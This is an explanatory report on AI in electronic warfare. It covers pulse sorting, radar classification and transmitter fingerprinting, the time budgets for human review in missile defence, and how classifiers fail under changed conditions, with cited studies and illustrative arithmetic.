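# AI in Electronic Warfare and the Trade-off Between Speed and Verification

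## Electronic warfare and the place of AI in it

Electronic warfare (EW) is military action to detect, use, disrupt or protect signals in the electromagnetic spectrum, mostly at the radio frequencies that radars, radios and satellite navigation share. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad et al., 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, traces EW's importance to the Second World War, when Britain gathered intelligence from radio signals and jammed them. Software has done part of this work for decades. AI now sorts and identifies signals, and in some designs it also picks the response, often faster than a person could look at the result. How much checking an output needs depends first on how the machine produced it.

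### Support, attack and protection

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides EW into three branches. One of them, electronic support, means detecting, locating and identifying emitters by listening for their signals. An emitter is anything that transmits, such as a radar, a radio or a jammer. The radar warning receiver on a combat aircraft is a simple example of electronic support. Without transmitting anything itself, it picks up the pulses of radars that sweep across the aircraft, matches them to a type of radar, and alerts the crew if that type can guide a missile.

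Electronic attack means jamming or deceiving an opponent's receivers. In the lecture *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026), who co-wrote a textbook on AI in EW, explains the two basic kinds of jammer. A radio jammer overpowers the transmission a distant radio is trying to receive. A radar finds its target by detecting the echo of its own pulse, so a radar jammer interferes with that echo.

Electronic protection means keeping one's own signals working under interference. The usual example is a radio that jumps between frequencies many times a second in a pattern only friendly radios share, so that a jammer fixed on one frequency disrupts only fragments of the message. The boundaries between the branches of electronic warfare are not quite settled. Vedula and colleagues also count flares and evasive flying as protection, while the primer includes only protecting access to the spectrum.

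### One pulse through a conventional system

When a ground radar sends a pulse, a little of its energy reaches the antennas of an aircraft's warning receiver, along with every other transmission in the band. The receiver scans for bursts of power and turns each one into a short record called a pulse descriptor word. *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025), a paper on signal sorting, lists the usual contents as time of arrival, radio frequency, pulse width, amplitude and direction of arrival. Later steps mostly use this record instead of the wave itself, so they lose whatever the measurement leaves out.

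The next step is sorting, which engineers call de-interleaving. Pulses from all the emitters in range arrive in one stream, and the system has to split it into one train per emitter. Suppose radar A sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and radar B sends one every 700, starting 250 microseconds later. The receiver logs pulses at 0, 250, 950, 1,000, 1,650, 2,000, 2,350 and 3,000 microseconds. The gaps between neighbouring pulses are 250, 700, 50, 650, 350, 350 and 650, so radar A's interval of 1,000 is not among them. The software has to recover it by testing which pulses, most of them not adjacent, are evenly spaced, with help from their frequency, width and direction. A missed pulse interrupts that even spacing.

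*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) calls sorting "the first and most critical stage" of the processing, because identification, location and threat assessment all start from the sorted trains. A sorting error can therefore affect all three. If the software merges two radars into one train, the resulting interval matches neither radar, and later steps have no obvious way to detect the mistake.

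The system next compares each train with the threat library, a stored list of known signals that gives the source of each signal and how to respond to it. Vedula and colleagues call this step a "memory game". Analysts build the library from earlier encounters. A clear match counts as an identification, and partial or missing matches are recorded for later study. Operators once did the comparison by hand, using printed tables.

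If the match is a threatening radar, the crew gets a warning. The aircraft then jams the radar, releases decoys or turns away, and the stored response settings may already specify which countermeasure to use. The warning settings are harder to choose than they look. In 2021 ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, gave the example of a receiver set to alert on every signal in L-band, a range of frequencies around 1.3 gigahertz. Air surveillance radars use that band, but so do satellite navigation and ordinary communications, so the alarm would sound almost constantly. The programmer therefore narrows the setting to certain waveforms. This prevents the false alarms, but a dangerous radar whose signal falls outside the narrower description no longer triggers an alert.

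### Why fixed libraries are under strain

The library reaches the aircraft in a mission data file, which combines it with response settings for that aircraft or system. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual that governs these files in the US, requires data on the characteristics of enemy radars, friendly military systems, other foreign military systems and commercial transmitters, because the receiver has to recognise them all. Vedula and colleagues explain that the file cannot describe a signal or a response outside the range for which engineers designed the file and the code that reads it.

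This worked well while hardware fixed the signal. Chain Home, the British system of 1938 and the first operational military radar, was wired to send 25 pulses a second, each 20 microseconds long. For some later radars, changing the waveform meant swapping a circuit board. In a software-defined radar, a program generates the waveform, so the owner can change it without changing the hardware. The library may then describe a signal the radar no longer sends. It also has no entry for a mode that the owner has never used within range of a listening aircraft. Writing, testing and distributing a new mission data file, known as reprogramming, took weeks at best and sometimes years when Vedula and colleagues studied it in 2021, so air forces are now trying to do it in hours.

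Some radars also change their parameters from one pulse to the next. *BladeSEI* (2026), which presents a dataset for recognising individual radars, notes that such changes can make conventional sorting fail. In the example above, radar A would no longer have a regular interval of 1,000 microseconds for the sorting to find. Because sorting happens before the library is used, a bigger library would not fix this.

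The volume of pulses adds to the difficulty. In *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a white paper from the French defence company Thales, Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues put the load on a radar EW system at up to tens of millions of pulses a second, depending on how many emitters are in the area. At ten million, pulses arrive 100 nanoseconds apart on average, compared with 40 milliseconds for Chain Home. The figure is an upper limit, and the white paper gives no measurements to support it. Thales also sells EW equipment, so it has an interest in the conclusion that only AI can cope. But the general point does not depend on Thales's word, because Vedula and colleagues found that the US reprogramming process was already struggling with the spread of new conventional radars before software-defined ones were a factor.

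### Where AI enters the chain

Sorting and identification are the most natural places to start. A learned model can group pulses by their similarity across many measurements at once, while older software looks for steady intervals between pulses. A classifier can then assign each signal to one of several known types and attach a confidence score, though it can be wrong even when the score is high. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025), the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute $6.4 million in 2024 to extract features from threat radar signals, group millions of pulses, and pick out signals that are not in any threat library.

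A finer version of the task is to recognise the individual transmitter rather than only its type. Small manufacturing differences leave traces in the waveform, which *BladeSEI* describes as hard to imitate, provided that a system can recognise them reliably when the waveform and operating conditions change. This proviso matters because changing waveforms made the older methods fail.

AI can choose countermeasures. Courtat and colleagues describe software that adjusts jamming and decoys against all the threats an aircraft faces at once, within the available power and frequency bands. The system can also record how a radar reacts to one jamming technique and use the result to choose the next. AI can advise commanders too. The Thales white paper proposes analysing the positions of an air defence network's radars and the order in which they switch on, to find corridors through which a raid might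 survive. According to Haigh, signal-level work takes seconds or less, while planning and management take minutes to days. Staff officers may therefore have time to discuss a plan that AI produces, but signal-level outputs can be out of date before anyone reads them.

Courtat and colleagues therefore see no reason to involve people when AI replaces older methods for processing close to the raw signal, since people never took part in that work. For higher-level tasks, they say the software should support an operator, who validates newly discovered signals. Their advice on higher-level tasks is sensible, but they dismiss human involvement near the raw signal too quickly. People could stay out of conventional sorting partly because engineers had written its rules and could trace a failure back to one of them. A learned model's failures are harder to trace, and all later processing still depends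 on its output.

Vedula and colleagues suggested introducing learning systems more cautiously, proving them first on stored recordings and aboard support aircraft before putting them in fighter cockpits. Adoption has been slower than publicized. Sue Robertson, director of the firm EW Defence, told ADBR in 2021 that industry's claims often looked weaker after detailed analysis, especially for listening systems. In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that some tools had reached testing and evaluation but not full operational use.

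### Fixed rules, fixed models and systems that learn

The more ambitious uses of AI in electronic warfare are usually called cognitive electronic warfare. Haigh defines a cognitive radio-frequency system as one that understands and predicts the electromagnetic environment, makes goal-directed decisions to improve its own performance, and learns from its own actions. It must do all of this "at mission-relevant timescales with minimal human supervision".

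Others use "cognitive" more loosely. Courtat and colleagues apply it to any integration of AI into EW, and ADBR defines it similarly. A signal classifier that never changes after it leaves the factory is cognitive by their definitions but not by Haigh's. Anyone who has to approve or operate a system described as cognitive should ask which meaning is intended, because the appropriate kind of testing depends on it.

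Ordinary automation follows rules and tables that people wrote. A warning receiver set to L-band alerts on L-band signals until a programmer changes the setting. It can be badly wrong, but it makes the same mistake every time, and an engineer can read the entry that caused it.

A model that stays fixed after training gets its behaviour from examples, and no one can look that behaviour up in a table. Haigh, in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a trade journal's account of a podcast interview, compares it to the software that scans luggage at an airport. Testers can still run the model on signals that were not in its training data and count the errors, and the same model is then used in the mission. The test results hold as long as the signals in the mission resemble those in the test.

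A system that learns in use removes that last assurance. ADBR gives the example of a receiver that logs, over several sorties, that a signal from an L-band surveillance radar sometimes precedes one in X-band, a higher range that fire-control radars use, and that the aircraft's jammer and decoys go into action whenever it does. The system learns to treat the sequence as dangerous and may start the countermeasures without alerting the pilot. It also learns that L-band alone is fairly harmless. Recognising the dangerous sequence is useful, but discounting L-band alone could get someone killed because, as Courtat and colleagues point out, air defence networks divide up their tasks precisely to reveal a shot as late as possible. The defenders therefore benefit if the system discounts the threat until the X-band signal appears.

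Such a system is also awkward to test. Haigh proposes testing the learning process as well as its latest product, by measuring how fast the system learns, how much data it needs, how stable it stays, and whether it can judge its own confidence. Vedula and colleagues add that copies of one system on different aircraft could, at least in theory, learn from different surroundings and disagree about whether an emitter is a threat. They also note that a system under test might learn the quirks of the test range's transmitters instead of the enemy radars they imitate.

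These are points on a scale, and real designs fall between them. For example, Haigh recommends training a large neural network before the mission, freezing nearly all of it, and letting only the final layer change in flight. Testers can then examine most of the system using ordinary methods and concentrate on the layer that changes.

### What there is to verify

For a commander, verification means any check, before or during use, that an output is reliable enough to act on. Examples include a laboratory trial and a pilot's glance at a second sensor. This definition is broader than the engineer's, which is testing a product against its specification.

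Both the input and the label can be checked. Courtat and colleagues warn that intercepted radar data are generally incomplete and sometimes mixed with other signals, so it is useful to check whether the receiver caught enough clean pulses to support any conclusion. A second receiver, a known location or an expert may confirm the label, and Thales suggests running the older processing alongside the AI and merging the results. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if both start from the same badly sorted pulses.

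A system can label a radar correctly and still recommend a poor action. Jamming that radar may also block the aircraft's own radio, which Vedula and colleagues report as a known problem. The action therefore needs its own check against friendly use of the spectrum and the limits a commander has set. The last check is whether the radar actually lost the aircraft. This is the most direct evidence available, but it arrives after the decision. Haigh includes comparing expected with observed effects in the cognitive loop, and says in the JED interview that armed forces have historically been weak at it.

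Every check takes time, which the opponent can also use. Acting on an unchecked output may mean jamming a friendly radar or using decoys on a harmless signal, but waiting for the check may mean getting the right answer after the missile has arrived. A commander can do some of the checking beforehand, through testing and pre-authorised limits, and some afterwards, but the rest has to fit the time the situation allows. The US Air Force manual already contains one such choice. When a foreign radar's signal appears to have changed, a reprogramming centre can ask intelligence analysts whether the change is real, but centres "do not await a validation assessment" before they begin work. This wastes some labour if the change is not real, but it means the new file is already under way if it is.

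## How long each decision can wait

A radio under jamming may have to change frequency within thousandths of a second, while an air force can spend months on a new threat library. AI can speed up both tasks, but people have time to check the result only for the library. Any check has to fit within the decision window, which is the time between having an output and the last moment when acting on it is useful. The windows in the table are illustrative orders of magnitude, and individual systems can fall outside them.

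| Decision | Window | Who decides | What AI shortens | What AI leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing frequency or jamming waveform | Milliseconds or less | The equipment, within limits that engineers and commanders set beforehand | Choosing among a very large number of settings | The signal's travel time, and the wait to see whether the change worked |
| Protecting a ship or aircraft from a missile | Seconds | The crew, or an automatic mode that the crew switched on earlier | Sorting, identification and choice of countermeasure | The missile's speed, the distance at which sensors first pick it up, and the time a countermeasure needs to work |
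| Judging an unfamiliar emitter | Seconds to minutes | An EW operator or the aircrew | Comparing the signal with known types and earlier recordings | The small number of observations, and the uncertainty about what the emitter's owner intends |
| Using an emitter's location for a strike | Minutes to hours | A commander with authority to fire, advised by intelligence staff | Calculating the location and matching it with other reports | The rules on evidence, the weapon's flight time, and the chance that the emitter moves |
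| Reprogramming | Hours to months | The reprogramming centre and the command that releases the file | Analysing recordings and drafting new entries | Testing on real equipment, approval, and delivery to each aircraft |

### Changes faster than a person can follow

According to Haigh, radio-frequency systems observe and decide in "milliseconds or faster", and software can control more than a thousand settings on a single transceiver (a combined transmitter and receiver). A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. In that time, a radar that sends one pulse every millisecond sends 200 pulses.

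As with ordinary frequency hopping, nobody approves these changes one at a time. People decide beforehand which bands the equipment may use, how much power it may transmit, and which friendly signals it must leave alone.

A radar pulse takes a millisecond to reach an aircraft 150 km away and return, and better software can't shorten that time. A radar that changes its waveform therefore has to wait at least a millisecond at that range for the first evidence of whether the change helped.

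### A time budget for one missile

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is fairly close. If the antenna is 20 metres up and the missile is at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it at roughly 27 km. The missile covers that distance in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second.

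The crew can't use all of that time to decide. The radar usually has to detect the missile several times before software can form a steady track, and the ship then has to identify it. The countermeasure also takes time. Nulka, a decoy that looks like a ship to the missile's radar, has to fly a path that lures the missile away, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 53* (2019), a fact file on the decoy's launcher. The following budget uses invented delays to show the arithmetic.

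| Illustrative budget | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First detection to impact | 90 s | 30 s |
| Confirming the detection and forming a track | 6 s | 6 s |
| Identification | 5 s | 5 s |
| Launching the decoy and luring the missile away | 12 s | 12 s |
| Left for a person | 67 s | 7 s |

The time left for a person to decide is the distance divided by the missile's speed, minus 23 seconds of fixed delay. Because that delay stays the same, tripling the missile's speed cuts the person's time by about 90%. Above about 1,170 metres a second, the person has no time to decide.

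AI mainly helps with identification here. Cutting that step from five seconds to one gives the crew 71 seconds instead of 67 against the slower missile, which hardly matters, and 11 instead of 7 against the faster one, which might. If reflections from the waves hide the faster missile for its first 9 km, the ship loses ten seconds, and even an instant classifier would leave the crew only two. In that case, a better radar or a sensor on another ship would help more than a better classifier.

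Published figures are in the same range. A U.S. Navy budget document for fiscal year 2018 gives a ship less than 30 seconds between its first chance to detect a supersonic sea-skimmer and impact. Defense Industry Daily's *SSDS* gives 45 seconds for a missile at three times the speed of sound. The missile would travel about 46 km in that time, so the figure must be based on a higher antenna or a higher-flying missile. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* calculates that during a ten-second reaction time, a missile travels 3.43 km at the speed of sound and 10.28 km at three times that speed.

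There is also some evidence from combat. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS Carney against Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, told reporters that the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". According to Task & Purpose, this included judging whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and making sure that nobody was out on deck. Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* shows that he meant anti-ship ballistic missiles, which don't skim the sea. He also didn't separate the time his crew needed from the time the missiles allowed. Still, against the faster missile in the example, everything before the decoy's launch has to fit into 18 seconds, so a crew that took 20 would be too late.

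Navies deal with this by making part of the decision in advance. The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) links a US warship's sensors and weapons, and the ship's officers enter the conditions under which it may engage automatically or semi-automatically (Whitely, 2001, *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*). The system is still in service. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, described a version that connects radars, an EW system, missile launchers, a gun and operator workstations.

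Whitely illustrates the idea with a fictional attack, adapted from a planning document. An aircraft leaves busy civilian traffic near a coast, and the ships change its label from "assumed friendly" to "assumed hostile", then to positively hostile only when missiles separate from it. The officers, who entered their engagement rules earlier that evening, use the semi-automatic mode first and the fully automatic mode for the last missiles. The story shows what the designers intended, not how well the system performs. Faster processing could not have removed the delay in confirming that the aircraft was hostile, because there was nothing conclusive to detect until it launched its missiles.

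### Waiting for evidence

The same problem is harder when the emitter is unfamiliar. The signal matches nothing in the threat library, and the operator can listen for longer, ask another aircraft what it hears, or treat the signal as hostile straight away. Haigh warned at a conference of the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for EW, that novel emitters "can be lethal in sub-minute time frames" (Shephard Media, *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*). In the 2026 lecture, Haigh adds that a rare radar mode may be lethal before the receiver has observed it several times.

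Extra time therefore helps only if it brings extra evidence. An operator who studies one short intercept for ten minutes gains no new evidence. Haigh's solution is to build scientific principles and engineering knowledge into the model so that it can learn from a single observation. This is probably the right direction for very short windows, but the conclusion then depends on the new radar behaving as the engineers assumed, and one observation does little to test that assumption.

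A decision to strike often has to wait for a better location. A receiver normally measures the direction a signal comes from, and an error of one degree at 20 km puts the estimated position about 350 metres off to one side. Staff draw the remaining uncertainty as an ellipse on the map. Faster software can calculate the ellipse sooner, but shrinking it much usually requires a measurement from a different position, and someone has to get a receiver there.

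According to the U.S. Army's *Multi-Domain Operations Range Guide* (2024), a training handbook, rules of engagement determine whether a unit may fire on an electronic location alone or must first confirm the target with another source. They also set the largest error ellipse a unit may fire at. A unit whose ellipse is too large has to wait, even if its software produced the ellipse quickly.

The process can still be fast. The same guide reports that in current conflicts eight minutes pass between someone identifying an emission and artillery landing on its source. The unit that transmitted therefore has less than eight minutes to move. The guide doesn't name the conflicts or say how much of the time went on analysis and how much on approval.

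### What happens to the time that AI saves

Suppose an intelligence cell takes ten minutes to locate each emitter, and one officer reviews the results. The officer receives six locations an hour and can spend ten minutes on each. New software then cuts the analysis to one minute.

If the commander still wants six locations an hour, the officer still has ten minutes for each. The cell can use the nine minutes the software saves to collect another intercept, or it can pass the location on sooner. If the commander wants all sixty locations the software can now produce, the officer has one minute for each. An officer who spends five minutes on each will clear twelve an hour, and the queue will grow by 48 an hour.

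A supplier may truthfully say that its software saves analysts nine minutes per emitter, but whether they use that time for checking depends on how many outputs the commander expects. A buyer should ask how many outputs are expected before accepting the tool as an aid to verification.

Sometimes time can be saved without any loss of judgement. Defense Industry Daily reported around 2009 that crews defending many US ships had to work through numerous manual steps on systems with separate displays. Connecting those systems saves the seconds crews spent moving information between them and leaves more time for the decision.

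Communication delays can also use up the time that AI saves. A classifier on an aircraft may produce an answer in a fraction of a second, but if the reviewer is on the ground, the answer has to travel there and the approval has to come back. Haigh lists limited or no connectivity among the normal conditions for such equipment. In EW, the opponent is also likely to be jamming the link. A rule that requires remote approval therefore needs a second rule for what the system does when the link fails, and that second rule may apply at the most dangerous moments.

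Testing causes the equivalent delay in reprogramming. A ten-day process might consist of three days of analysis, four of testing, and three of approval and delivery. If AI reduces the analysis to an hour, the new file still takes just over seven days, and testing accounts for more than half of that time. Anyone who wants a faster process will try to shorten testing next, but testing is where the centre would find the AI's mistakes.

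### The argument from an opponent's speed

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues for removing people from some decisions. It says AI can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation to almost nothing, but can't do the same for the time a person needs to decide. An opponent who also lets the machine decide will therefore act orders of magnitude faster. Human review is then a disadvantage as well as a safeguard. It may also protect little, because a reviewer who has no time to assess an output can only approve it, which adds delay.

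The article doesn't apply this argument to every decision. It accepts that people add real value in planning and intelligence analysis, and that most of the autonomous capabilities now entering service lack the evidence that would justify trusting them. It also calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. These limits are sensible, and anyone who repeats the argument should include them.

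Its figures come from computer security. In one industry tracker, for example, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. But an attack through a network has almost no travel time, so analysis and approval can take up nearly the whole cycle. In much of EW they take up a smaller share, so the argument is correspondingly weaker.

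Human reaction time matters most clearly in missile defence. Seven seconds is enough for a trained officer to glance at a display and press a button, but little else. An opponent without a launch officer can fire sooner, which could be decisive if both sides are racing to shoot first, but the missile still takes 30 seconds to cross the last 27 km. The case for an automatic mode depends on those 30 seconds, so it is just as strong when every opponent keeps a person in the loop.

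When a jammer and a radar adapt to each other, the opponent's speed matters a great deal because each side is responding to the other's last change. Neither side can have a person approve each change, so removing human approval would gain nothing. An advantage would have to come from better receivers, better algorithms, or wider limits on what the equipment may do.

In an artillery strike, the time saved by removing human approval depends on how long approval takes. If it takes 30 seconds of an eight-minute process, removing it saves about 6% of the time. If approval instead means a five-minute wait for a senior headquarters, everything else takes eight minutes, and the target moves after ten, the shells land three minutes too late. Removing approval would solve this, but a commander could also keep the decision with a person by letting an officer at the guns approve the strike in 30 seconds,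 provided the error ellipse around the target's estimated location is within a limit the headquarters set in advance. This would work because most of the five minutes is spent waiting for permission.

Some delays have even less to do with reaction time. The U.S. Army guide requires units to give at least 90 days' notice when they need spectrum support for EW systems in training. For jamming, the request goes to the U.S. civil aviation and communications regulators, and the unit must supply two telephone numbers that the aviation regulator can call to stop the jamming. AI might help fill in the forms, but the regulators would still have to approve the request.

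An opponent who removes approval also loses the chance to catch mistakes before they happen. According to the Army guide, US units jammed themselves during two decades of combat in which the Army had the spectrum practically to itself. An opponent whose jammers act without approval could make the same mistake more often, in a far more crowded spectrum, and might not find out until its own radios stopped working.

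## How AI identifies a signal and how it gets it wrong

Neural networks that recognise individual transmitters are right nearly every time in some published tests and only about one time in eight in others. The tests differ mainly in how closely their conditions match the training conditions, so anyone deciding how much to check an identification needs to know which tests the mission resembles.

Sorting, classification and the recognition of individual transmitters can each fail in a different way. A good system can also label a signal as unknown.

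### Separating the pulses

The network in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* turns each pulse's record into a point in an abstract space, rather than looking for even spacing between pulses. Training moves points from the same emitter close together. A clustering program then treats each dense clump of points as one emitter, so it doesn't need the number of emitters in advance. In a small-scale test, giving the network the pulses' actual arrival times instead of just their order raised its score from 0.37 to 0.87.

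That score is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It falls when a group contains another emitter's pulses or is missing some of its own. In simulated streams with five emitters, the network scored 0.83 when the receiver caught every pulse and 0.75 when it missed 30% of them.

The network did much worse on a harder public benchmark. *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,000 simulated pulse streams with up to 110 emitters, many of which overlap in frequency, pulse width and direction. On part of this data, the network scored 0.58. Each batch of 256 pulses came from nine emitters on average, but the network reported about 19. A conventional sorter scored only 0.44 and reported about 18. The network grouped pulses better, but both tended to split one radar into several, so an operator who trusted either would see roughly twice as many emitters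 as there were.

The network also handled only about 15,000 pulses a second on an ordinary computer chip. A crowded area might produce ten million a second, more than 600 times as many. Faster hardware and a better clustering program would close part of that gap.

### Missing and mixed pulses

Courtat and colleagues treat missing pulses, mixed pulses, and interceptions shorter than the radar's full pattern as features specific to radar EW. They warn that models often perform badly when developers ignore these features during training.

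Missing even a small share of a radar's pulses can make it harder to identify. If a receiver misses 10% of pulses at random, it has about a 35% chance of catching ten in a row. If it misses 30%, the chance is under 3%. When a radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, missed pulses leave gaps of 2,000 or 3,000 microseconds in the received signal. If the receiver happens to catch only every second pulse, the radar looks like one that sends a pulse every 2,000 microseconds, and the system may misidentify it if the threat library contains such a radar.

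A working receiver can miss pulses because it is tuned to another part of the band. Gunn and colleagues simulated one receiver that covers the whole band at once and another that sweeps from 0.5 to 18 gigahertz, covering 500 megahertz at a time. The streams from the sweeping receiver contain about 30,000 pulses on average, compared with about 960,000 for the other. That is roughly the share expected from a receiver tuned to a thirty-fifth of the band at any moment.

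A short interception causes a different error. Suppose a radar repeats a pattern of eight different intervals and the receiver picks up only three of them. Several library entries may contain the same three, and the software has no evidence for choosing between them. Mixing pulses from different radars is worse because the merged train can look complete. *WVEmbs with its Masking* criticises existing sorting methods for often assuming that the receiver detects every pulse and that the signal is much stronger than the noise. Even the Turing data leave out reflections from terrain and buildings, which reach the receiver as delayed copies of the original pulse.

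### Naming the type of signal

Once the pulses are in separate trains, a classifier can examine the waveform inside each pulse. Many radars sweep the frequency during a pulse, called a chirp, while others shift the phase of the wave in a coded sequence. A common approach is to turn the pulse into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequency changes over time, and feed it to a network built for recognising images.

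*AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated dataset of 30 waveforms at five signal-to-noise ratios, from +6 to −6 decibels (dB). At +6 dB the signal has about four times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −6 dB the signal has about a quarter of the noise's power. Across five networks, Cocks and colleagues found that frequency-modulated signals were easier to classify than phase-modulated ones, especially in heavy noise. A frequency sweep leaves a visible line across the spectrogram, while a phase shift leaves only a faint break.

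Most of the earlier classifiers reviewed have accuracies above 90%, but the figures are hard to compare because developers tested them on private data with between 5 and 14 types of signal. Yang and colleagues, for example, reached 99.6% at −6 dB and 92% at −10 dB with only six types. The error rate rose from one in 250 to one in 12 over a drop of 4 dB, which is smaller than the drop caused by doubling the distance to the emitter.

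Reflections may matter as much as noise. Shen and colleagues included them and reached 81% accuracy at −10 dB with 12 waveform types, while Tang and colleagues reached 95.5% at the same noise level with the same number of types. Neither group released its data, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the reflections. A buyer should ask for results at several noise levels, the number of types tested, and the errors for each type, because a good average can hide a dangerous waveform that the classifier usually gets wrong.

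### Recognising one transmitter

A crew that knows a radar's type knows what it can do. By recognising the individual transmitter, an analyst can also tell whether today's radar is the one that was 50 km away yesterday or a second one of the same model. This recognition relies on traces left by the transmitter's oscillators, filters and amplifiers, which are much fainter than the waveform itself, so less noise is enough to hide them.

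For *BladeSEI*, researchers from University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory recorded radar pulses sent over the air by 12 radios of the same model in a chamber that absorbs echoes. When the signal was about 300 times stronger than the noise (25 dB), the best network at identifying which radio sent a pulse had an F1 score above 0.98. At 10 dB, it scored 0.71 on a plain pulse and 0.57 on a chirp. At 0 dB, every method was close to guessing, which is right one time in 12.

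Even the score at 25 dB probably overstates how well the network can identify radios. The test pulses came from the same four-second recordings as the training pulses, and each radio had its own recording, so the network could have learned features of the recording instead of the radio. The researchers also set the radios' filters narrower than the chirp, which exaggerates the differences between units. On the other hand, they bought all 12 radios in one batch to make the units as similar as possible. They also recorded on a second day, on three more receiver channels, and with the radios heated on a 70 °C hot plate, but left tests across days, channels and temperatures to later work.

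In *TrustAgent-RFF*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of network on each of five sets of recordings from commercial radios, then tested them on the same radios under new conditions. The accuracies below are averages over the six networks.

| Recordings | Radios | What changed | Accuracy, same conditions | Accuracy, new conditions | Errors among answers with at least 90% confidence |
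|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 12 | Distance | 88% | 13% | 84% |
| WiSig | 120 | Day | 89% | 45% | 45% |
| Bluetooth | 18 | Location | 95% | 61% | 14% |
| LoRa | 25 | Day | 52% | 18% | 52% |
| NetSTAR | 20 | Day | 49% | 44% | 3% |

The ORACLE result is the most worrying. The networks learned from recordings at four distances and were tested at four others between them. The transmitters hadn't changed. The networks had presumably learned both the radios' own imperfections and how the signal looked at each training distance.

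These were commercial communication radios and the samples were very short, so the percentages don't apply to military radars. In each of the five sets, the network that scored best under the old conditions did not score best under the new ones. This is a more general warning, because an air force that chooses a product by its laboratory accuracy may choose the wrong one.

A new receiver can cause the same problem, because its own filters and amplifiers also leave traces in the recording. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) presents a method for receivers absent from the training data. Trained on four receivers, the method reached 71% on recordings from a single day, better than the methods it was compared with.

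Calibrating the new receiver against the old one can help. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% at 24 dB, though only in simulation, after both receivers have captured signals from the same transmitter. An air force can do this with its own radios at any time. For a foreign radar, it would have to fly both receivers within range and wait for the radar to transmit. Replacing a receiver or an antenna is a reason to test individual recognition again before relying on it.

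### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

Most classifiers choose from a fixed list of known types. They calculate a score for each type and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the scores for radars A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1. When the scores are converted to percentages, radar A gets about 94%. If an unfamiliar signal resembles none of the three and the scores are −5, −8 and −9, radar A still gets about 94%, because the conversion depends only on the differences between the scores. The percentage measures how well A matches compared with B and C, so it can be high even when the signal doesn't look like A.

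This also limits accuracy. If 10% of the signals on a mission are of types not on the list, a classifier that must choose from the list will get all of them wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 90%.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Out of 1,000 identifications at 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. Developers can check this on labelled signals and adjust the scores if the classifier is overconfident. But the adjustment becomes less reliable the more the mission's signals differ from the labelled ones, and developers don't have labelled recordings of a new radar mode.

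The last column of the table shows how often the networks were wrong when they reported at least 90% confidence. If they had been calibrated for the new conditions, at most about 10% of these answers would have been wrong. The actual figure was 84% in the ORACLE test and 3% in the NetSTAR test, and an operator could not have told from the confidence score alone which setting applied. Raising the required confidence to 99% did not remove the problem, according to Liu and colleagues.

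### Recognising that a signal is unknown

The obvious remedy for misidentification is to let the system label a signal "unknown". Thales's Com*, a tool for identifying communication signals, does this when a signal's signature fits none of those it has stored, and it suggests a few similar waveforms. The operator decides whether any is right and can add a new waveform from a few examples. Courtat and colleagues don't publish error rates for the tool, but the division of work is sensible because a person judges the uncertain cases and has some evidence to work from.

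Any such system needs a threshold for how different a signal must be before it counts as unknown. A low threshold catches more new signals but also rejects more known ones. For example, a low threshold might catch 90% of unknown signals and wrongly reject 10% of known ones, while a higher one might catch 70% and reject 2%. Both rates matter, especially since new signals are usually rare and false rejections can quickly outnumber them.

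Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown signal gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but an operator works with one threshold, so the two error rates at that threshold are a better guide to what the operator will experience.

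Both measures also depend on which signals the testers used as unknowns. Testers usually remove some signal types from the training data and check whether the system flags them as unknown. This is easy if the removed types look very different from the rest, but a real new mode may differ from a known one in only one way, particularly if the same manufacturer designed both.

The counter-drone company DroneShield says its RfAI-3 detection engine can identify both known and uncatalogued drone emissions, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*. To judge a claim like this, a buyer needs to know how many unknown emissions the engine misses, how many ordinary signals it flags as drones, and how the company chose which unknown emissions to test.

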